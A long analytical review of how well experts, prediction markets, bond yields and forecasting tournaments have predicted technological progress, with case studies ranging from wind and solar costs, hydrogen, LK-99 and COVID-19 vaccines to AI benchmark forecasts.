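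Part of the error was bad luck, because interest rates and steel prices fell and the survey had told the experts to ignore such changes. But for onshore wind, correcting for them narrows the gap by only about 5% of the cost. A single outcome beyond a 10% estimate doesn't prove overconfidence, but together with the narrow ranges that Meng and colleagues found, it makes overconfidence likely. The two studies overlap, though, since both cover wind costs up to 2019.

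For onshore wind, the experience curve would have done no better than the experts. The long-run learning rate was 10–20%, consistent with the experts' middle forecast, but the actual rate from 2014 to 2019 was 35–46%. For offshore wind, the experts did better than the trend. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected a fall, although they underestimated its size.

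Some kinds of expertise also helped. The most accurate forecasts of offshore costs tended to come from a group the researchers had picked beforehand as leading experts. For onshore wind, people who knew the whole system did better than specialists in one component. Whether someone worked for a company, a university or a government made no measurable difference. The more accurate experts had also been more optimistic, but costs fell so sharply that any optimist would have done well.

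Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020. These experts predicted percentage cost declines similar to those in the 2015 survey, but started from the lower costs of 2019, so they expected onshore wind in 2050 to cost 43% less than the 2015 group had predicted.

### Solar power: the IEA and Greenpeace

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, has repeatedly made a similar mistake about solar power. Its *World Energy Outlook* is among the most widely used sources of energy projections, but even its most progressive scenarios since 1993 have vastly underestimated solar's growth, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025).

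Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that annual solar installations would stay about level, even though they had been growing rapidly (Koomey, *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*). The main scenario in its 2018 outlook even had demand for solar panels declining steadily until 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). In 2022 the world installed about 230 gigawatts of solar, roughly a fifth of all the solar capacity it had by the end of that year.

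Underestimating production also leads forecasters to overestimate costs. Suppose a forecaster expects solar capacity to double once in a decade, but it doubles three times. If each doubling cuts costs by 24%, the forecaster predicts a cost of 76% of today's level, but the actual cost is 44%. The IEA's cost figures were out of date. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign group, complained that solar costs in 2015 had already fallen to the levels the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015).

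The IEA's main scenario projected what would happen under policies that governments had already adopted or announced, so subsidies introduced later explain some of the error. However, they don't explain why the agency assumed costs for 2025 that the industry had reached ten years earlier.

Some outsiders came much closer. RenewEconomy's *Graph of the Day* reports that the consultancy Meister Consultants Group compared 15 years of projections for solar and wind capacity, and only the most aggressive, such as those from the environmental group Greenpeace, were near the actual growth. Greenpeace's advanced scenario projected 2,000 GW of solar capacity by 2025, whereas the main scenario in the IEA's 2021 outlook implied about 1,365 GW. The world had 1,185 GW at the end of 2022 and would reach about 1,880 GW by the end of 2025 if installations continued at the 2022 pace.

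Greenpeace was closer on capacity, but this is weak evidence that it understood the market better. Its 2015 scenario assumed that the world would reach 100% renewable energy, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA’s unrealistic renewable scenarios*. Such a scenario starts from a goal and works out how much solar power the goal requires. The IEA's own scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, published in 2021, implied about 1,900 GW for 2025, close to Greenpeace's figure. Solar capacity roughly followed both paths even though the world was not on course for either goal.

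Greenpeace would presumably have called for rapid growth whatever the evidence, so its scenario would have been badly wrong if solar had stalled. The scenario also wasn't the work of laypeople, because Greenpeace published it jointly with the wind and solar industries' trade associations, which knew the technology well and had a commercial interest in optimism.

Extending the trend could also lead to errors, by overestimating solar growth where the IEA had underestimated it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that trend continued. Growth has since slowed, with capacity rising by 24% in 2022, and solar still supplied only a few per cent of the world's energy in the mid-2020s.

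### Hydrogen and air capture

Forecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament that included both superforecasters and domain experts, made the opposite mistake about two younger technologies. One was hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the other was direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the median forecasts for 2024 with the outcomes:

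| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, dollars per kg | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| CO2 removed by air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The generalists' forecasts were closer than the experts' on both questions, but still far off. Hydrogen cost more than twice as much as the experts expected, and air capture removed a sixtieth of what they expected. Air-capture plants were already removing about 10,000 tonnes a year when the tournament took place, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. This comparison covers only two questions, and the XPT recruited its experts to study threats to humanity, so they weren't necessarily specialists in electrolysers or air capture.

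The history of solar power may have encouraged the optimism. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (August 2022), one superforecaster argued that "clean energy has consistently beaten ambitious cost reduction projections." Atouife (2024) likens electrolytic hydrogen and air capture to solar and wind power when they were expensive and had only niche uses. But solar and wind succeeded, and a forecaster who compares every new technology with them will overlook the ones that stayed expensive.

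### Why the errors went in opposite directions

Solar panels and wind turbines had decades of cost data, and factories produced them in large numbers, while air capture had only a handful of plants. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. When little of a technology exists, production can double many times in a few years, and small disagreements about the learning rate become large disagreements about cost. After five doublings, a learning rate of 10% leaves the cost at 59% of its starting value and a rate of 20% leaves it at 33%. For a mature technology whose cumulative production doubles only once in the same period, those rates leave the cost at 90% and 80%.

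The air-capture forecasts depended even more on how quickly companies could build plants. Going from 0.01 to 0.32 million tonnes in about two years takes five doublings, and reaching the experts' 0.60 takes almost six. A correct learning rate would not have helped anyone who expected that much construction. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* likewise finds that growth is hardest to project early on, when there is little data.

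A long cost record isn't enough for a reliable forecast without mass production. Nuclear power has decades of cost data, yet *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the technologies whose progress forecasters have overestimated. Nuclear plants are large projects built on site, so builders have fewer chances to repeat and improve the same design. A similar contrast appears in the IEA's *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*, which forecasts that solar will provide about 80% of renewable growth over five years but cuts the outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter, partly because of rising costs.

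Meng and colleagues' median forecasts were too high for five of six technologies. Two of the six were electrolysers, so at least one type of electrolyser was cheaper by 2019 than forecast. XPT forecasters, however, predicted the price of hydrogen, which also depends on the cost of electricity, finance and building the rest of the plant. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts of electrolysis costs can differ greatly even with the same learning rate, depending on whether the forecaster applies it to the whole plant or to each part separately, and on whether they assume that experience in one region lowers costs in another.

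Trancik and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that energy experts are too pessimistic because they dwell on obstacles and underestimate how small improvements add up. The hypothesis fits solar and wind but not the XPT results, so adjusting every expert forecast towards faster progress would be a mistake. That adjustment would have improved the 2015 wind forecasts but made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

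Researchers may learn more from experts by asking about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each project had to customise them. They then used the learning rates of comparable technologies to estimate future costs. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. However, companies had already built all three technologies in large enough numbers to leave a cost record.

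## Prediction markets on technology

Traders in a prediction market lose money when they forecast badly, or points on sites that use play money, whereas an expert who gives a bad answer to a survey about wind costs loses nothing. People therefore have a reason to avoid questions they know little about, and anyone who spots a wrong price has a reason to correct it. Both incentives should make prices accurate if enough people trade, but contracts on technology have attracted few traders.

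### How a trade moves the price

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a company launches a product by June, and the cheapest one on sale costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the launch has a 60% chance values each contract at 60 cents, so he expects to make 20 cents on each one he buys at 40. He buys all the contracts offered at 40 cents, then those at 45 and 55, and stops when the cheapest one left costs 60. The price is now close to his estimate. A second trader who thinks the chance is only 50% can profit by selling near 60, which pushes the price back down. Trading pauses when nobody with money left wants to buy at the lowest asking price or sell at the highest bid.

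On sites with few users, a computer program often takes the other side of every trade. The economist Robin Hanson devised a widely used rule for such programs. A trader who moves the price from *p* to *p*′ receives

*b* × ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* × ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not.

The site chooses *b*, and a larger value means traders must risk more points to move the price. With *b* at 100 points, a trader who moves the price from 40% to 60% wins 40.5 points if the event happens and loses 40.5 if it doesn't. If the trader believes the probability is 60%, the expected gain is 8.1 points. The gain or loss is *b* times the change in the log score, so traders do best on average by moving the price to the probability they believe.

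Whether the final price matches the traders' average belief depends on how they bet. For example, 100 traders might each have a dollar, with 60 of them thinking an event has a 65% chance and 40 thinking it has a 5% chance. If they all bet their whole dollar, the price settles at 60 cents, because $60 then buys 100 "yes" contracts and $40 buys 100 "no" contracts at 40 cents each. That price is well above their average belief of 41%. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that prices can differ from average beliefs in this way.

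The gap disappears if traders bet more cautiously, staking only the share of their wealth that maximizes its long-run growth. The price then equals their average belief, weighted by wealth. This weighting makes the price more accurate when good forecasters have already won money from bad ones, but less accurate when a rich trader is confident without being a good forecaster.

### What distorts the price

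When a market has few traders, its price can stay wrong for a long time because nobody bothers to correct it. The Kalshi exchange launched in July 2021 with weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccinations. These attracted an average of only $8,000 each, according to Asterisk (2026). One contract asked whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in late December. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved "yes". Events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen, but this was one of several big misses.

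More trading doesn't always mean better forecasts, though. Across thousands of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts in the same article, higher volume went with higher accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Possible explanations in the article are that the busiest short markets attract badly informed people, or that a few people place very large bets.

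Long-term questions have a different problem, because traders' money is locked up until the question resolves. Suppose an event five years away has a 95% chance of happening and a safe bond pays 4% a year. To match the bond's return, a buyer should pay no more than 78 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Contracts on unlikely events can be overpriced for the same reason. If an event has almost no chance of happening but its contract costs 5 cents, a trader who bets against it must put up 95 cents to win 5. That return is only about 1% a year, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Some exchanges now pay interest on open positions, which reduces the problem.

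Bettors also tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern known as longshot bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it with 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. The method fits this equation to past prices and outcomes:

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the price and *f* is how often events at that price happened. (This *b* is unrelated to the one in Hanson's rule.) If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before closing. If *a* is 0, a *b* of 1.32 means that 10-cent contracts pay off about 5% of the time and 90-cent contracts about 95%.

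This matters for technology because many important questions are about events years away. But Le's longest category includes everything beyond a month, and the analysis excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so it gives little guidance on how to read a 2% price for a breakthrough in 2035.

Finally, a price reflects how traders expect a contract to resolve, which can differ from what its title suggests. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model use Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, so traders have to predict what voters will like. If the rules are vague, traders also have to predict how judges will interpret them. Suppose an invention has a 70% chance of working, and the judges have an 80% chance of ruling "yes" if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 for "yes" should then trade at 59 cents, even if every trader agrees on the 70% figure.

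### Play-money markets on science

The Foresight Exchange was an early test of markets on scientific questions, in which users bet imaginary dollars on how unresolved questions would turn out. David Pennock of NEC Research Institute and three colleagues analyzed its prices and published their results in *Science* (ScienceBlog, 2001). They found that prices "strongly correlate with observed outcome frequencies" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Idea futures in Science*). In their longer report, *The Power of Play*, they call the prices reliable indicators of uncertain future events.

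The strong correlation between prices and outcome frequencies was encouraging, since the players had no money at stake, but it doesn't show that the prices were well calibrated. If 20-cent contracts paid off 10% of the time, 50-cent contracts 35% and 80-cent contracts 60%, prices and frequencies would correlate perfectly even though every price was too high. Pennock's team also compared the prices with outcomes, not with scientists' forecasts of the same events, so the study doesn't show that the players knew more than specialists.

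George Mason University ran a larger attempt, SciCast, until 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. SciCast's questions were specifically about science and technology, and it used Hanson's rule. Traders could also link questions, for example by forecasting that a new battery would sell well if its price fell below a certain level. When the forecast for the battery's price changed, the program updated the forecast for its sales.

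SciCast recruited partly through scientific and engineering societies, so many of its traders had technical training. Its organisers mainly compared the market's forecasts with a simple average of participants' forecasts. This comparison tests whether a market is a good way to combine opinions, but not whether outsiders beat specialists, because the same people made both sets of forecasts.

### Markets inside companies

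Markets run inside companies are easier to compare with experts, because companies often pay someone to produce an official forecast. In a 1998 study, Gerhard Ortner described an internal market at Siemens in Austria, where employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline. The market correctly predicted that the project would be late, while the company's usual planning tools still suggested it could finish on time.

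This was only one project, and software projects are often late, so always predicting a delay might have worked equally well. The traders were also hardly laypeople, since employees who work on software know about problems that may not appear in the official plan. A market lets them act on this knowledge without telling their manager that the project is in trouble.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries (unnamed in the published version of the paper). They report that the markets at all three firms improved on experts' forecasts. The clearest comparison comes from Ford, which employed experts to forecast its weekly vehicle sales. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', according to *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015).

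A 25% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 13% smaller, which is useful but modest. If the market and the experts had been equally accurate, a gap this large would have appeared by chance about one time in ten. Weekly car sales also suit a prediction market better than new technology does, because traders soon learn whether they were right and can improve.

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that when Google's employees traded on the company's future, their prices were too optimistic. New employees tended to trade on the optimistic side, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, and averaging helps less when neighbours make the same mistakes. But the inefficiencies at the three firms generally shrank over time.

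Researchers may be more likely to study successful markets, and Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the overall record of corporate markets as mixed. The textbook chapter *Prediction markets* concludes that these markets often beat traditional methods, particularly when the question is well defined and the relevant knowledge is spread across the organisation. The Siemens deadline fits that description, but the question of whether an untested technology will ever work often doesn't, because nobody in the organisation may know the answer.

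### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

Ordinary share prices can also reveal technical information. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bombs. This was secret, so he checked which producers of the candidate materials had seen their shares rise. He correctly concluded that the fuel was lithium. RAND withdrew his paper and had it destroyed.

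Joseph Newhard repeated the exercise in a 2014 paper, *The stock market speaks*. He looked at share prices around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, which used lithium in a solid fuel. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America rose by 48% within three weeks and ended the month 28% higher. Over the whole year they returned 461%.

Alchian, a layman in nuclear physics, had learned something that the weapons designers wanted to hide, but he didn't know more than they did. The share price may have risen because people who knew about the government's lithium orders bought shares or talked to people who bought them. In that case, Alchian used the price to infer what some insiders already knew.

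It is also only one success. Nobody can check Alchian's original paper to see how clear the answer looked at the time, and Newhard already knew that lithium was correct. Shares in small mining companies can rise sharply for many reasons, and an analyst without a short list of candidate materials could easily have picked the wrong one.

### LK-99

Traders did worse with a supposed superconductor in 2023. In late July a team in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. No known material does this, and one that did could transform power grids and medical scanners. Videos of small samples partly floating above magnets spread online.

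Many specialists were sceptical from the start. Michael Norman, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, told *Science* in the first week that the team "come off as real amateurs" and that some of the data looked fishy. Traders on Manifold, a play-money site, were much more hopeful, and the market's probability of a successful replication rose to roughly 50% in early August. This was partly because of a new theoretical calculation from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which found that LK-99 might have some features common in superconductors but didn't show that it was a superconductor.

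Prices collapsed as laboratories failed to reproduce the result. By mid-August researchers had traced the sudden drop in resistance to a copper sulphide impurity, and a team in Stuttgart had made pure crystals that were insulators.

The physicists were right to doubt the claim, though most never gave a probability. A 50% forecast for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.25, whereas a sceptic's 5% would have scored 0.0025. Specialists remembered earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity that had failed and could see what was wrong with the data, while most traders had to guess which experts to believe.

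A prediction market's price can rise and then fall without traders having overreacted. In May 2026, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. If 19% was right, the price should eventually fall to zero in about four out of five such cases. A single case can't show whether 19% was too high, so researchers need large samples.

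### A million resolved questions

The largest sample so far comes from *The knowability of the future*, a Tel Aviv study of calibration published in *PNAS* in October 2026. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from a decade of questions in 12 fields (Blizovsky). Calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026). Forecasts became more accurate as the deadline approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

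The platforms tend to overestimate the likelihood of technological events, perhaps partly because technology questions often ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and products and experiments tend to run late. People who enjoy betting on new technology may also be unusually enthusiastic about it.

The bias doesn't show that markets generally overestimate how quickly AI will progress. A sample of technology contracts can include product launches, company decisions and scientific claims, and a correction that works for launch dates may not work for forecasts of AI ability. The study compared the platforms' forecasts with outcomes, not with domain experts' forecasts. If experts were even more optimistic about the same events, the traders would still have beaten them.

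Le's analysis can't settle the question because it has no separate category for technology, but it does show how much calibration differs between fields. Political prices on Kalshi were much too close to 50%, so a 70-cent contract a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Prices for the next day's weather were too extreme. Le's model did poorly at predicting one field's calibration from the others, so these figures can't be relied on to correct technology prices.

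A well-calibrated market can still forecast less accurately than a poorly calibrated one. On Kalshi, political contracts had by far the worst calibration, with prices missing the actual frequencies by an average of 11.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for sports. Yet politics had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185, because political prices distinguished much better between events that happened and events that didn't. Sports prices were mostly close to the right odds, but the contests were hard to predict.

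Contracts on AI are a small part of this record. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi went on sports. An Asterisk article counted only dozens of AI contracts in early 2026, with a total volume of $25 million, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with these markets, but he also created Google's current internal prediction market and says he has long been optimistic about prediction markets.

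Few studies compare public markets with other forecasters on the same questions and dates. One exception, Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compares Polymarket with superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.102 compared with Polymarket's 0.126. The comparison includes 1,756 daily forecasts, but forecasts of the same decision on successive days are nearly identical, so the effective sample is closer to 25. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions.

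The operator of another market, Hypermind, claims to match its larger rivals. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports an average calibration error below one percentage point over 1,141 markets and 12 years. If a much smaller market is as accurate, then the billions of dollars traded elsewhere have added little accuracy. But the platforms asked different questions, and differences in difficulty could hide a real gap. AI systems now compete with traders too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that one such system was less accurate than busy markets, but that combining its forecasts with the markets' was more accurate than using the markets alone.

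### Crowd wisdom and inside information

A market can be right because many people each know a little, or because one person already knows the answer. In October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado surged on Polymarket hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Norwegian officials investigated. Those bets made the price more accurate, but if someone had leaked the result, the improvement doesn't show that crowds forecast well.

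Employees can also profit from inside knowledge of AI releases. In December 2025 the press reported that a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon had won about $1 million betting on which people and topics Google would list as its most searched of the year. The account had earlier made about $150,000 betting on when Google would release its AI model Gemini 3. These profits suggest inside knowledge but don't prove it on their own.

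*Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also described an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which found that 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Some of those people might have been following rumours, but it would be surprising if all 13 had independently opened accounts that week.

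Bets by insiders make prices more accurate, and some economists would welcome them for that reason. But if a market predicts a model's release better than academics do, the winning forecast may have come from a lab insider, in which case one group of experts outpredicted another. The Yale study that traced Polymarket's accuracy to about 3% of its traders is consistent with this, although most of that 3% could also be skilled outsiders.

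An employee who knows that a launch is planned for Tuesday can trade on that knowledge, but no insider knows when AI will be able to replace most office workers. A good record on release dates is therefore weak evidence of how well markets forecast AI over ten or twenty years.

### Interest rates and transformative AI

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and its investors routinely lend money for 30 years. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that the bond market can be used to forecast AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer higher interest to attract money, so real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise.

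A standard formula in economics expresses the first part of the argument:

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer having money sooner, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year in ten years, average growth over 30 years would be about 21%, and the 30-year interest rate should be about 22%.

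Real interest rates are far below that. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5% when the argument first appeared in January 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. Chow and colleagues also checked the theory's main assumption using surveys from many countries, and found that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real rates. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

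The argument is strong against the view that investors are confident of explosive growth, but much weaker against the view that they consider it possible. In the example above, a 10% chance of explosive growth raises the 30-year rate only from 3% to about 3.35%. An extra dollar is worth almost nothing to people who have become very rich, so investors value the bond almost entirely for what it pays in the other 90% of cases. A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years has nearly the same effect. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth raises the rate only to about 5.3%. Government borrowing and central bank policy can easily move rates by a third of a percentage point, so a 10% chance is very hard to detect.

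Critics have also questioned whether investors who expect transformative AI would move bond prices. Someone who foresees it can borrow now or bet against long-term bonds, but may have to wait many years for others to agree, and could run out of money first. Someone who expects extinction can profit from such a trade only if interest rates rise beforehand. A few well-informed people may therefore be unable to correct a market in which most investors have never considered the question.

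Another objection is that the simple formula treats everyone as one average person and so ignores who would get richer. If workers expect AI to take their jobs while the owners of AI companies collect the gains, workers may save more to protect themselves, which pushes interest rates down. Uncertainty about future growth can have the same effect. Interest rates could therefore be low even if many people believe AI will transform the economy.

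*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were few releases, and other economic news also moved yields in the same weeks.

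## Forecasting tournaments: skilled generalists against specialists

A market price combines everyone's bets, so an outsider can't easily tell which traders are skilled. Forecasting tournaments keep each person's forecasts separate. Participants give a probability for each question, and the organisers score them all on the same events, so after about a year they know who forecasts well. Researchers identified the superforecasters this way, then began comparing them with specialists. The best-known claim from this work is that superforecasters using public information were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read secret reports.

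### The 30% claim

The claim goes back to a tournament that IARPA, the intelligence research agency that also funded SciCast, ran for four years from 2011. Five teams from universities and companies forecast world events, and the Good Judgment Project won. Its forecasts were 35–72% more accurate than the other teams', according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project.

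On 1 November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepted messages. Readers later took the source to be an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues. That study contains a similar number, 34.7%, but its 139 questions ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and fewer than a fifth of them had closed when the column appeared. Ignatius may have seen figures from the year before. No comparison from that year has been published, so the claim now depends on Goldstein's study.

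The analysts' forecasts in that study came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a thinly traded market open only to people with access to classified systems. Good Judgment's came from the weighted pooling formula described earlier, called All Surveys Logit.

The formula's last step, pushing the combined probability away from 50%, often helps because people who each hold a different piece of evidence tend to be too cautious individually. If ten people with separate reasons all say 70%, the true probability is likely to be higher. One simple version of the adjustment squares the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02. But for events that really happen 70% of the time, the adjustment worsens the average score from 0.21 to 0.23.

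The analysts' market had no such adjustment. The gap nearly disappeared when both sides used markets, and the plain average of Good Judgment's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. So the size and direction of the gap depended on how the researchers combined the forecasts. Choosing the formula after the event probably matters less than it seems, because several of the project's other formulas came within 2% of the chosen one.

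The scoring rule may also have helped Good Judgment a little. The study averaged each question's Brier score over the days the question was open, which gives forecasters a reason to overstate the probability of an event that could close the question early. Suppose a question stays open for at most two days, and the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and no chance on the second. If the event happens, the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only half. A forecaster who believes the first-day chance is 20% therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 33%. Good Judgment rewarded its survey participants under this rule, whereas both markets rewarded traders under a version of the log score.

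After critics raised these points in 2022, Good Judgment conceded that it had no data comparing superforecasters directly with analysts, since only a few dozen people in the pool were superforecasters. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler added that the project ran a market only for superforecasters in the tournament's fourth year, and that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If All Surveys Logit beat the analysts' market by 34.7% in one year and the superforecasters' market matched it in the next, the superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts too.

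This inference is reasonable, and it removes the objection that a formula had an unfair advantage over a market, but it combines results from different years and questions. A bigger problem is that Good Judgment had picked its superforecasters for accuracy from thousands of people, while the analysts' market was open to anyone with access who wanted to take part. A market restricted to the most accurate 2% of analysts would probably have improved too. The comparison is therefore good evidence for selecting people by their record, but weak evidence about whether expertise or secret information helps.

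Motivation may also have differed. Good Judgment's participants received a $150 gift card for a year's work, while some analysts may have treated their market as a break from their job. Access to classified reports could also have made some analysts' forecasts worse, since experiments show that people give secret information more weight than public information of the same quality. The published data can't separate these explanations.

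Another group of researchers tried to score the analysts' written reports, which seldom contain numbers, by asking readers to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. In 2019 the psychologist David Mandel pointed out that some readers' estimates were far more accurate than others', with average Brier scores from 0.145 to 0.362. These scores correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the same readers' personal forecasts. The readers seem to have read their own opinions into the reports, although a correlation based on about five readers is not very reliable.

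### What the 2022 review found

The criticism of the 30% claim came from a review of the whole literature by technicalities and colleagues, usually cited under two of their names, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin. They were 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public, but called this almost trivial because people who enter tournaments follow the news more closely and put in more effort. They were also fairly sure that good forecasters beat simple models, but the XPT later put this in doubt.

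One review found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. In several, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good average. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well at predicting disease. Only one comparison, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

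Even the classic work in this field, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), doesn't test the claim. It found that specialists gained little from narrow knowledge of one country or region, which resembles Wise's result for technology. The book has a reputation for showing that well-informed amateurs match specialists, but its "dilettantes" had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. Undergraduates did far worse than both the dilettantes and the specialists.

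Warren Hatch, the head of Good Judgment, objected that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, and said that the best forecasts come from combining superforecasters with experts. His objection is fair, but the lack of such studies equally weakens the claim that superforecasters are better. Ezra Karger, who helped run the XPT, gives a more modest summary of the earlier evidence in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that in some domains ordinary people's pooled forecasts were as accurate as experts', or maybe more accurate.

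Being labelled a top forecaster doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. In another tournament, CSET Foretell, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the team of official "top forecasters".

technicalities and colleagues also suspected that machine learning might be an exception, because it is technical enough for specialist knowledge to pay off. They were only 40% confident that competent machine-learning researchers with an interest in forecasting would be a better choice than generalists. Tournaments on AI soon began to test that guess.

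### When would there be a COVID-19 vaccine?

Before 2020 the fastest new vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop. In late June 2020 Patrick Kane and colleagues at McGill University asked 28 vaccine specialists, mostly North American academics with long experience, when the general public would be able to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Their typical best guess was autumn 2021, with summer 2021 as the best case. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021.

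The specialists were therefore too pessimistic, though much closer than a forecast based on the history of vaccines would have been. US officials did better, having given early 2021 as the likely date. One of them was Anthony Fauci, an immunologist whose institute had helped to develop one of the leading candidates. He was as much a domain expert as anyone in the survey, and was closer to the work.

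It is harder to say whether crowds did better. Good Judgment asked superforecasters when companies would have distributed enough doses in the United States for 25 million people, which could happen months before the general public had access. The superforecasters could revise their answers as trial results arrived, while the specialists answered once, in June. A forecast made in November, after two large trials had succeeded, would look better than theirs because it drew on more evidence.

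### Steinhardt's contest on AI benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and identify images altered to fool it. About 60 to 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark through Hypermind, the company whose market was described earlier.

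| Benchmark | Hypermind's forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both results on language models fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect it to reach 52% until 2025, so AI was three years ahead of their schedule. Progress on altered images was slower than they predicted.

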